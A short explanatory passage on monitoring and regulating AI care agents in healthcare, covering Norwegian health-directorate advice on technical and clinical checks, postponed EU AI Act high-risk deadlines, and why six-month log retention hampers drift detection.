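The Norwegian Directorate of Health adds that highly autonomous systems will need more extensive monitoring. It recommends technical checks, such as running new versions on a fixed set of test data, and clinical ones, such as comparing the system's output with what happened to patients.

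These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Not every care agent will count as high-risk under the Act, so a hospital has to establish which of its agents do.

Six months is a short time to keep logs for detecting drift. A clinic that deleted its logs after six months could not compare its renewal agent's referrals this autumn with last autumn's, when the mix of patients was probably most similar.
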